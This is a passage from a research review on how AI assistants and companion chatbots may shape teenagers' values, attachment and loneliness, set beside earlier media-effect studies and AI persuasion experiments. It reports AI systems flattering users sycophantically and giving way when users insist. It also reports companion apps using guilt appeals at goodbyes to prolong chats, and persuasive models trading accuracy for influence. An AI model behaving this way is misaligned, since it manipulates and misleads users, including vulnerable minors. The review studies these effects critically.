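Both Claude studies concern a service for adults that few teenagers use. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 3 per cent of American teenagers had ever used Claude, compared with 59 per cent for ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. So neither the 25 per cent for sycophancy on relationships nor the 1 in 2,100 can be used as an estimate for teenagers. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies even for adults, because the models behave differently and attract different people. All of these conversations took place before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

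Any assistant gets only the user's side of a quarrel, so the problem of the absent party should carry over fully. The tendency to give way when users insist probably carries over in part, since companies train assistants in broadly similar ways. The subject of a conversation may also matter more than who the user is. ChatGPT seemed to agree uncritically a little more often with the people who had symptoms of depression, but Sehgal and colleagues found that this difference did not hold up once they accounted for the subject, the model and the users' characteristics. If the same is true of age, sycophancy would be uncommon across all of a teenager's conversations, because most are about schoolwork, but much more common when she asks about her mother.

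The idea of value judgment distortion is harder to apply to teenagers because it assumes that a person already has values of her own. A 45-year-old who has always put family before career has departed from her values if, after weeks of advice, she starts to judge her choices the other way round. A 15-year-old who is still working out whether tradition or independence matters more to her may not yet have settled priorities to depart from. Sharma and colleagues note that children appropriately defer to their parents' guidance. A teenager who asks her grandmother "was I wrong?" is learning in the usual way, and she may be doing the same when she asks an assistant. A scale designed for adults could therefore rate ordinary teenage questions as worrying. It could also miss real influence, because an assistant can help to form a teenager's values without overriding any she already holds.

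A 13-year-old might also take a verdict like "your father is toxic" more to heart than the adults in these studies did, since younger adolescents moved further towards other people's answers in the experiments on social influence. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies can repeat the analysis. OpenAI already estimates which of its users are under 18, so it could adapt the analysis for teenagers, run it on their conversations and publish the rates without anyone reading what they wrote.

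## Attachment to assistants and its effect on human contact

A teenager who feels close to an assistant may be more willing to adopt its outlook, much as adolescents who identify with their parents are more willing to accept their parents' values. Closeness could also affect values indirectly, if the teenager sees other people less or confides in them less. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly in adults, but have measured closeness, loneliness and human contact rather than values.

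### Parasocial bonds and attachment

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how audiences came to feel that they knew performers on television and radio. A host might look into the camera, chat as if to a friend and come back at the same time every week. Horton and Wohl called such relationships parasocial because they run in one direction, so that a viewer could follow a host for ten years without the host learning her name.

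Many teenagers form one-sided bonds with celebrities and other figures they admire. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which teenagers often imagined friendships with celebrities who seemed likely to understand them. Teenagers also turn to admired figures when they are uncertain and copy traits they would like to have. These bonds can improve their mood and make them less lonely, but intense ones may lead to withdrawal or obsessive checking, especially among teenagers who are already isolated.

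Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" describes a bond with something that replies. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports that some keep the term because a chatbot has no independent human experience, however intimate the conversation feels. Others find it too narrow, since a chatbot can answer the user, remember earlier exchanges and change the course of a conversation. In Namvarpour and colleagues' own account, three features make a chatbot seem to return the user's interest: it responds to what she has just written, draws on past conversations and appears to have a personality. A companion app can combine all three, while a television character has only the last, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could respond but normally kept no lasting history with anyone.

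An assistant has the first feature and, if its memory is on, the second. Its makers can strengthen or weaken the third. The word "parasocial" therefore only partly fits, because the assistant will not miss the girl who doubted her prayers if she stops writing, but it does answer her.

Attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain young children's ties to their caregivers, gives a stricter test of how much a bond matters to someone. A child who is attached to someone seeks to be close to that person, treats them as a safe haven when frightened or upset, and is distressed at losing them. A boy who uses ChatGPT every day because it is good at chemistry isn't necessarily attached to it in this sense. But if he turns to it first whenever his parents argue, and is miserable when an update changes how it talks, he shows at least two of these signs. The theory also describes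 the caregiver's role, and ChatGPT can't fill that role the way a parent can, for example by fetching him from a party that has gone wrong.

Attachment is easily confused with trust, reliance and dependence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, complains that researchers treat all four as points on one scale. Trust is expecting the assistant to be competent or safe, and reliance is deciding to hand it a task or judgment. Yan reserves "dependence" for cases where people lose control of their use or it harms the rest of their lives. The boy could rely on ChatGPT for all his chemistry without being attached to it. He could also be attached to it and still sleep, study and see his friends.

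### A warm chatbot and a plain one

How close a teenager feels to a chatbot may depend partly on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. A chatbot's style can encourage this. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested the effect of style on 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. It is one of the few experiments on chatbots to include anyone under 18.

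Parents and children each read two short conversations, in random order, in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the warm version, the chatbot writes in the first person, says it cares and promises, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the plain version, it says that AI does not have feelings, and describes what many students go through and what research has found. The advice is much the same in both versions, and each pupil decides to try speaking to the group the next day.

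Among children, 67 per cent preferred the warm chatbot, 14 per cent preferred the plain one and 19 per cent thought them equally good, excluding 31 who wanted neither or were unsure. Parents were more cautious, with 53 per cent choosing the warm chatbot and 29 per cent the plain one. Most parents in Pew's survey, by contrast, were uncomfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot at all.

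The children also rated both chatbots on five-point scales. They found the warm one emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 for the plain one), more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and more likeable (4.38 against 3.77). They also trusted it somewhat more (3.95 against 3.64), but Kim and colleagues do not list trust among the differences that held up in their further checks. The researchers describe the two styles as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness ratings (4.29 against 3.88) was not statistically significant. That difference is larger than the one in trust, however, so the experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot can adopt the plain style without seeming less helpful to children.

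Parents gave family relationships an average score of 46.6 for children who preferred the warm chatbot and 51.9 for those who preferred the plain one (d of about 0.5), on a scale where a reference population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Children who preferred the warm chatbot also reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents rated their friendships lower than those of children who liked both. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups, and the differences in isolation were too small to be sure of.

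These results give some support to the first prediction, that teenagers with weaker relationships will confide in assistants more, although preferring a warm transcript is not the same as confiding. Most of the children, about 60 per cent of the sample, chose the warm transcript, and their family relationships were only about a third of a standard deviation below the reference average. Kim and colleagues compared them with the roughly 35 children who preferred the plain chatbot.

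The children in the experiment read a chatbot's messages to somebody else and did not chat with one themselves. Reading that a chatbot cares about another person is different from reading at midnight that it cares about you, and a style that appeals for 175 words might become tiresome after a month. The two versions of the chatbot also differed in several ways. The plain one was honest about having no feelings, but it was also rather stiff, saying at one point that AI "knows being ignored can be upsetting for students your age". The children may have minded the stiffness more than the honesty. An assistant could say it has no feelings and still write kindly, but the experiment did not include that version.

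### What teenagers write about their attachments

The two Reddit studies already mentioned describe how strong some attachments become. In the first, Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 318 posts on the Character.AI forum by writers who indicated they were 13 to 17. One had created a character as a father figure and found comfort in him. Another had deleted the app but still thought about the characters every day, and felt they had been abandoned. A third had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app, and regretted it.

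The second study, by Namvarpour and colleagues, is much larger. It collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Another said a character was dead after an update changed its personality. A third woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. These accounts show all the marks of attachment, including distress at loss.

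The guilt a teenager may feel about leaving a chat is understandable, because some chatbots encourage it. One writer described a character that seemed upset whenever the user planned to be away. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six large companion apps, five of which responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics kept people chatting longer. A teenager who has learned to care about other people's feelings applies that lesson when she hesitates to leave, even though she knows there is nobody to hurt.

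Knowing that a chatbot is a machine evidently does not prevent attachment to it. These writers already knew that chatbots have no feelings, which complicates Kim and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots regularly remind young people of this. Such reminders might still help a confused 12-year-old, and a teenager has less to feel guilty about if an assistant never pretends to be sad at a goodbye.

A few posts touch on the writer's character, the closest this research comes to values. One teenager noticed that the characters they often played were affecting their behaviour and how they saw their own personality, and another was uncomfortable with how far this had gone. A third found it harder to be satisfied with real people after getting most of what they wanted from a chatbot. Others described benefits. One practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the confidence to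 tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in private first. This is very close to the rehearsal we would expect from Erikson's idea of a moratorium.

Neither study shows how common any of this is. In the first, 43 of the 318 posts (13.5 per cent) expressed attachment to a chatbot, but the researchers had found the posts by searching for words such as "attach", "obsess" and "addict". A boy who chats with a character for ten minutes and forgets about it has no reason to post, and the search would probably have missed him if he did. The larger study also used a search for signs of attachment and overuse. Its posts came from 3,523 accounts, while the Character.AI forum alone has over 2.5 million members, so thousands of sad posts could come from a very small share of users. Ages are also uncertain. When the researchers tested their classifier on 1,000 posts, it missed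 about a quarter of those by likely teenagers.

Most of the accounts also concern companion apps, whose characters have names and life stories, but people can become attached to assistants too. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and initially removed GPT-4o from the usual menu. Users who had grown fond of GPT-4o's personality were among those who objected, and the company restored the model for paying customers. It is not known how many of these users were teenagers.

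### Trials of chatbots and human contact

Forum posts also cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier or whether lonely people write more of the posts. Randomised trials can distinguish between these explanations. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72, with an average age of 34, to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships.

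Participants who most wanted company at the start anthropomorphised Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Most of this group thought the effects were good. But they scored no better or worse than the rest on a separate questionnaire about their social lives, so they may have been describing how much they liked Replika. Loneliness at the start did not predict anthropomorphism, which suggests that wanting company matters more than lacking it. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

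In a University of British Columbia trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. These students were closer in age to teenagers than the Replika users were, but many had presumably just left home, when a new acquaintance may be especially welcome.

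*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away. The researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in research. They asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day, and blocked access through the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. With an effect this small, about 54 per cent of the two-week group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group.

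The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, though their general well-being did not change. This is surprising because they had hardly used ChatGPT as a confidant. About 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In final written answers, about 8 per cent of the two-week group said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. AI may therefore displace human contact even when people are not looking for company, because practical questions used to give them a reason to talk to someone.

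There are reasons to be cautious about such a small effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. By the end, 26 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were the ones who left, giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropout and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations, among the 442 people who answered again.

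OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial that varied how people used a chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes the results as mixed, with heavy or emotionally expressive use linked to more reliance and loneliness in some cases, while other patterns of use suggested short-term relief. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the trial had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show whether the chatbot made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The findings on heavy use are also not truly experimental, because the researchers could assign a kind of conversation but participants largely decided how long to spend on it, and lonelier people may have chosen to spend longer.

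### Students followed over time

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students aged 17 to 24, with an average age of 19, three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were somewhat less lonely at the third, after allowing for how lonely they had been before. The same link between the first and second surveys was too weak to be sure of. In both intervals, however, students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious about dealing with people.

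The link with lower loneliness appeared among students who already had plenty of support from family and friends, and was close to zero among those with little. If this holds more widely, assistants may do least for the isolated teenagers who seem to have most to gain. Perhaps students use a chatbot to work out what to say to their friends, which would help only those who have friends. Hu did not measure what the students did after a conversation, so this is a guess.

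Hu does not claim that chatbots made students anxious. A shy student may find chatbots supportive and also grow more anxious as the semester goes on, without either causing the other. A statistical model that might have separated lasting differences between students from changes within each student did not produce a stable result. The sample was also unusual, since about 70 per cent of the students scored above the threshold for moderate depressive symptoms at the start.

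Evidence on younger people suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Wanting to escape from feelings, or to connect with someone, explained much of the link. This agrees with the first prediction and does not support the idea that chatbots made these adolescents unhappy. However, this is one study, and it did not measure whom the adolescents talked to.

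### How all these results can be true

The trials seem to disagree because each compared chatbots with something different. For example, a first-year student who asks ChatGPT how to cook rice and how to word a complaint to her landlord could produce all three results. If researchers take ChatGPT away, she asks her flatmate about the rice, they eat together, and she is slightly less lonely that week. If they leave her ChatGPT and add ten minutes of Replika each evening, little changes compared with a group playing Wordle, because neither activity takes the place of a friend. If they give her a fellow student to text, she gains an acquaintance.

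The trials were also small. With fewer than 80 people left in each group, a simple comparison of Replika and word games would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found an effect a third that size, so the comparison could easily have missed a similar effect of Replika. An average can also hide opposite effects. If a chatbot encouraged one shy person to ring a friend and gave another a reason not to, the two effects would cancel out.

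Length of use may be another reason. When people gave up ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer than among newer users, while daily minutes of use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, three weeks with a new companion app might be too short to change who someone turns to, but a 13-year-old who starts now will have had an assistant for five years by the time she leaves school.

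It is uncertain whether teenagers would respond as these adults did. The only experiment with under-18s found so far, by Kim and colleagues, involved no conversation. Most teenagers see their family and classmates every day whether they want to or not, so an assistant is less able to reduce their contact with people. But they use chatbots mainly for schoolwork, which used to give them reasons to talk to a parent. While helping his daughter with an equation, a father may hear that she doesn't want to be confirmed. If ChatGPT explains the equation instead, he loses that chance, even if she never tells ChatGPT anything private.

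None of this research tests the second prediction, that confiding in an assistant leads teenagers to confide less in their parents. The trials measured loneliness, time with others and how supported people felt. A teenager could score well on all of these while telling her family nothing important. The girl who doubted her prayers, for example, might still have lunch with her grandmother every Sunday without mentioning her doubts.

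Researchers could test whether an assistant can affect how much teenagers confide in their parents by giving some teenagers an assistant that often suggests talking to someone they know, giving others one that does not, and asking both groups every few months what they have told their parents. Recruitment would be awkward because a trial with 14-year-olds would normally need a parent's permission, and asking for it would reveal that their child confides in an assistant. The families that agreed would probably be those whose teenagers have the least to hide.

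## What earlier media did to young people's values

Television, radio and film have reached young people for generations. To study their effects, researchers have compared regions before and after a channel arrived, and have randomly assigned people to one film or radio drama rather than another. Most of these studies measured attitudes or behaviour, such as births or exam results, and several of the best concern adults.

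### Models, repetition and identification

Suppose the girl who doubted her prayers follows a television series in which a 16-year-old refuses to be confirmed. The psychologist Albert Bandura would have expected her to learn from the character's example and from its consequences. In an experiment he published in 1965, nursery-school children watched a film of an adult hitting an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied fewer of the blows than the others did. When Bandura then offered the children treats for showing him what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. All the groups had learned the behaviour, but the children who saw it punished were less willing to copy it. The girl may likewise learn from the series how to tell her parents that she won't be confirmed, and remember it for years without doing it. If the character's parents accept the decision, she may also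 conclude that hers would.

In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner began to study how watching a lot of television over many years affects people. He thought patterns repeated across programmes shape how viewers picture society, a process he called cultivation. If hardly anyone prays in the hundreds of programmes a teenager has seen, she may come to think believers are rarer than they are. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, most earlier studies had looked for changes after a single message or genre, whereas cultivation research looks at television as a whole. This research began with violence and later covered religion, sex roles and politics.

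Cultivation effects are small. Morgan and Shanahan's *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* found an average correlation of 0.09 between television viewing and viewers' beliefs. The latest meta-analysis, which pools 3,842 results from 406 separate samples, found 0.107, and the figure has barely changed over five decades. At that size, viewing accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs. If researchers split people in half by how much they watch, and again by how closely their beliefs match television's picture of the world, about 53 per cent of the heavier viewers would be in the half with the closer match, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

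Even this may overstate television's effect. Smaller samples gave larger correlations, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Critics cited in AURA Lab's *Cultivation theory* say the correlations can shrink or vanish once researchers allow for other differences between people, and that anxious people may simply watch more television. They also point out that Gerbner was thinking of three American networks that told broadly similar stories, and that television is no longer like that. A widely used assistant partly restores that situation, because its users all get their answers from one company's model.

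Identification means taking on a character's point of view and goals while the story lasts. The girl would feel the character's dread before the family dinner as if it were her own, whereas in a parasocial bond she would only feel that she knew the character. If people identify more easily with characters who resemble them, a story should influence those viewers more than others, and some evidence from Brazil supports this.

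### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazilian women had an average of 5.8 children in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991, although the government never adopted a policy to reduce births. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent. Much of the country watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of one network, Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 of them and found that 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had only one.

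Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues could compare births in each area before and after it arrived. Once an area had the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of the average. Two extra years of schooling had a similar effect. Births did not fall in the years just before the signal came, which makes it less likely that Globo was expanding into places where births were already falling. The effect is much too small to explain most of the national decline.

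Several other results suggest that the stories mattered, not just owning a television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after that year's characters. A rival network that showed imported programmes, which Brazilians generally didn't see as realistic portrayals of their society, had no significant effect on births. Births also fell more among women close in age to the main female characters, as we would expect if viewers identified with them.

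However, La Ferrara and colleagues found no significant effect on births among women aged 15 to 24. The reduction was 8 per cent at ages 25 to 34 and 11 per cent at 35 to 44. Younger women may still have been influenced, because the decline in Brazil came mainly from women stopping having children sooner, rather than starting later. If a 17-year-old decided after years of soap operas that two children were enough, her decision would not affect the birth records until her late twenties or thirties. The records also can't show whether she had come to value family less or independence more, or only thought that small families were now usual.

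### Cable television in India

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster came closer to measuring attitudes. They used a survey of 180 Indian villages, repeated in three successive years, during which 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. In the year cable arrived, women in those villages became less accepting of husbands who beat their wives, less keen for their next child to be a son, and more independent.

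Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and mostly got the same numbers, but they trusted them less. One of the six questions about wife-beating asked whether a husband might beat his wife for misusing household money. Jensen and Oster had described it as asking about a wife whose family failed to provide the jewellery or money expected of them. About 80 per cent of the women surveyed in the state of Tamil Nadu found a beating acceptable for misusing money, while 3.1 per cent in a national survey accepted one over the family's failure to provide jewellery or money. The misdescribed question contributed most to the result, and without it the effect of cable on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant.

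Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found no effect on women with no schooling, who made up more than half the sample. In Brazil, poorer and less educated households responded most. Perhaps the uneducated Indian women had less say in what the household watched, or saw less of themselves in it, but we can't tell from the survey. Because only 21 villages got cable, some of the other significant results may also be due to chance.

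### A reality show about teenage mothers

In June 2009, the American channel MTV began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that followed pregnant teenagers. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, compared areas where MTV was already popular with areas where it was not, and concluded that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, they credited the series with 24 per cent of the national decline in teenage births at the time. They also reported that it led to more tweets and Google searches about contraception. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found no such increase once they included weeks without new episodes.

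The same three economists had already challenged the main result in 2016. The comparison works only if teenage births in both kinds of area would have followed parallel trends without the series. If births were already falling faster where MTV was popular, the gap would have widened anyway. Jaeger and his colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis as if the series had begun in earlier years, and it still seemed to reduce births for some of those false start dates.

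In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, Kearney and Levine (2016) conceded that an imaginary series starting in mid-2006 would fail the test, but replied that births in 2006 had only continued an existing trend, whereas in 2009 they dropped suddenly below it. But when the critics let each area follow its own curved trend, the estimated effect in the original years shrank by about a third, and in one of the three longer periods they tried, it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a later version of the critique, the critics reported that the effect disappeared once they allowed trends to differ with an area's ethnic make-up or unemployment.

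In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020) drew lessons about the method from the dispute. Trends that were parallel in the past would not necessarily have stayed parallel, and failing to detect a difference does not prove there was none. The series may have prevented some births, but nobody can say with confidence how many. Even if the original estimate is correct, it does not show a change in values, because a girl who watches an exhausted 16-year-old with a newborn may want children as much as before but decide to wait.

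### A film in Uganda and a radio drama in Rwanda

Random assignment avoids the problem of trends. In Uganda, about 1,600 secondary-school pupils went to a cinema between a week and a month before their national exams (World Economic Forum, *Going to the movies helped these Ugandan students pass their exams*, 2017). Half were randomly assigned to see *Queen of Katwe*, about a girl from the slums of Kampala who becomes a chess champion, and the rest saw a different film. *Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) reports that 85 per cent of the younger pupils who saw *Queen of Katwe* passed maths, compared with 73 per cent of the others. Girls and weaker pupils gained most.

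That is a large effect for one film, and it is the best evidence here about people of school age. Bandura's account fits the result well, because the pupils saw someone like themselves work hard and succeed. The World Economic Forum also mentions an experiment in which a role model made a difference only if she had grown up poor. In the published version of her study, Riley adds that girls who saw the film were more likely to stay in education later. This might mean they had come to care more about education, or only that passing the exam had let them continue.

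The Rwandan experiment measured beliefs directly, though in adults. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck studied 480 people in 12 communities ten years after the genocide of the Tutsi. For a year, half the communities gathered each month to hear *New Dawn*, a radio drama about two villages whose quarrel over land leads to violence. In the story, a boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a movement for peace. The other communities heard a drama about health.

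*New Dawn* did little to change what listeners believed about prejudice and violence. They were no more likely than listeners to the health drama to think that marriage between groups brings peace, and were somewhat less likely to think that people recover from trauma, the opposite of what the scriptwriters intended. But the programme did change their sense of how people behave or ought to behave. A year of *New Dawn* would have lowered a person's chance of telling their children to marry within their own group from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. Listeners also became more willing to disagree openly. In private, both groups reported the same amount of mistrust in their communities. In front of their neighbours, 39 per cent of the health drama listeners' comments on this subject flatly denied any mistrust, compared with 7 per cent of the *New Dawn* listeners' comments.

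The contrast between norms and beliefs is probably less sharp than it looks. Nearly everyone already agreed with some of the belief statements, which left little room for the drama to increase agreement. And what people tell their children about marriage, which Paluck counted as a norm, could equally reflect their own values. Still, her results suggest that people can change how they act because of what they think others do, before their own beliefs change. When the assistant told the girl that doubt is common at her age, it was also making a claim about other people.

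### Parents who talk about what their children watch

Researchers use the term "parental mediation" for what parents do about their children's media. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* lists four practices: setting rules, talking about the content, using the media together and checking what the child has used. Talking about the content might mean that a grandmother watches a family drama with her granddaughter and remarks that real families don't make up in forty minutes.

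There is only weak evidence that parents' talk about media helps, and it concerns children's behaviour rather than their values. Collier, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?*, pooled 57 studies of parents' rules, talk and shared viewing. They found no significant relationship between talk and children's outcomes overall. When they analysed the outcomes separately, children whose parents talked about media were slightly less aggressive (a correlation of -0.08), less sexually active (-0.06) and less likely to use alcohol or drugs (-0.11).

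These correlations also don't show whether talk changes the effect of what children watch. According to *A matter of style*, rules are meant to reduce how much violence a child sees, while talk is meant to weaken the link between seeing violence and behaving aggressively. To test the second idea, researchers have to compare that link in families that talk and families that don't, and such studies have had inconsistent results. The effect of talk is also hard to isolate because parents who talk more tend to set more rules.

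Talking with children about a programme may improve their relationship with their parents more than it changes their view of the programme. In *How parental mediation relates to digital device use*, a survey of primary and secondary pupils, parents who talked with their children about devices and used devices with them tended to have better relations with them, while children whose parents set rules tended to use devices less. Better relations could still help parents pass on their values, but families that already get on well may talk more about everything, including television.

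### How assistants compare with broadcasting

The clearest effects came from stories. Both groups of Ugandan pupils went to the cinema, so the outing can't explain why one group did better. An assistant can tell a story if a teenager asks for one, but the girl got a few sentences about believers in general, which gave her nobody to identify with. No experiment found so far has tested whether an assistant's stories influence teenagers' values more than its advice does.

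An assistant is not an admired peer either, and the Brazilian results are indirect evidence that a character's similarity to the viewer matters. This may limit an assistant's influence on teenagers less than it seems, though, because the second London experiment on judging risk did not clearly confirm that young adolescents follow other teenagers more than they follow adults.

Brazilians who watched soap operas weren't looking for advice on how many children to have. Broadcasters can raise a subject with millions of people who had never thought about it, while an assistant mostly answers what a teenager asks. This should limit the subjects on which an assistant influences teenagers, but possibly not how strongly it does so, since the girl who had asked about prayer wanted an answer and meant to use it. Researchers have not yet compared the influence of broadcasters and assistants.

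Globo's writers, some of whom opposed the military government, deliberately put criticism of religion and traditional values into their plots. The makers of chat assistants say they aim for balance on disputed questions, but even a balanced answer can change what a teenager thinks is normal. For example, a girl who has never met anyone who left her church can learn from such an answer that some people do. No one has tested whether balance makes an assistant less influential with teenagers.

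Unlike a broadcaster, an assistant can also reply. If the girl thinks her grandmother would never forgive her, it can ask why and fit its examples to a churchgoing family with a confirmation four months away. Researchers have tested both replies and tailored messages in persuasion experiments, but mostly with adults and on opinions rather than values. Trust may also matter, because viewers know a drama is invented, whereas a teenager who asks an assistant for advice usually expects the advice to be sound. Surveys have measured whether teenagers trust a chatbot's advice, but not whether those who trust it go on to adopt the chatbot's outlook.

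Privacy from parents is the hardest difference to judge. Families often watched television in the same room, where a parent could object to what was on. *Fancying the New Rich and Famous?* notes that parents rarely share social media with their children in this way, because children use it on personal devices, and the same is probably true of assistants. If a parent's objections weaken the effect of a programme, an assistant that no parent overhears should have more influence, but there is little evidence that objections have this effect. Privacy could also reduce an assistant's influence. The Rwandans listened together, so each knew that the neighbours had heard the same story, whereas the girl was alone when she heard that doubt is common and has no sign that anyone she knows would agree.

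## Experiments on whether conversation with AI changes moral judgment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, which tested how much back-and-forth conversation and tailored arguments add to persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. Giving a model the participant's own reasons, or details such as age and party, added less than half a point to the shift on average.

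The models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories. Appeals to moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The models may therefore have changed what people believed about an issue more than what they cared about. The models' claims were not always true, since the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly 4 of the 10 points. The researchers caution that long, fact-filled conversations may be hard to bring about outside an experiment (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025). This is less of an obstacle when a teenager has started the conversation herself.

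In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in text chats about British policies. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and members of the public by 5. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The grandmother of the girl who doubted her prayers couldn't match that volume of argument either, but the girl has known her all her life, whereas the human persuaders in these experiments were strangers.

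### Moral judgments two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, which served as a control, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

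If a participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses, such as the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it brought up harms and duties. Among the 47 who returned, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. The control ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.38 over the same two weeks, so the high ratings fell by about half a point more on the nine-point scale. Low ratings changed more, rising from 3.19 to 4.67, but only 26 participants had given any.

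Some of this would probably have happened without a chatbot. Suppose a student who has just quarrelled with her own father rates the father who insists on a pilot's career an 8. Two weeks later, in a calmer mood, she gives him a 7. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A more ordinary measurement tends to follow an unusually high or low one, because chance helped make the earlier one unusual. This is a serious problem here because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where chance would also tend to move them. The control average of 5.58 can't reveal the problem, since it mixes high ratings, which would tend to fall, with low ones, which would tend to rise.

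Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into those above 5 and those below it. During the session, the high control ratings stayed about the same, while the high ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell, which is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly and the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower did not. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion, but it also means that the gap between the two sets was narrowing. They report no test comparing how the two sets changed from the start to the follow-up, which would show how much of the gap remained. Half a point therefore probably overestimates the lasting effect, and their claim that the effect grew stronger with time is doubtful.

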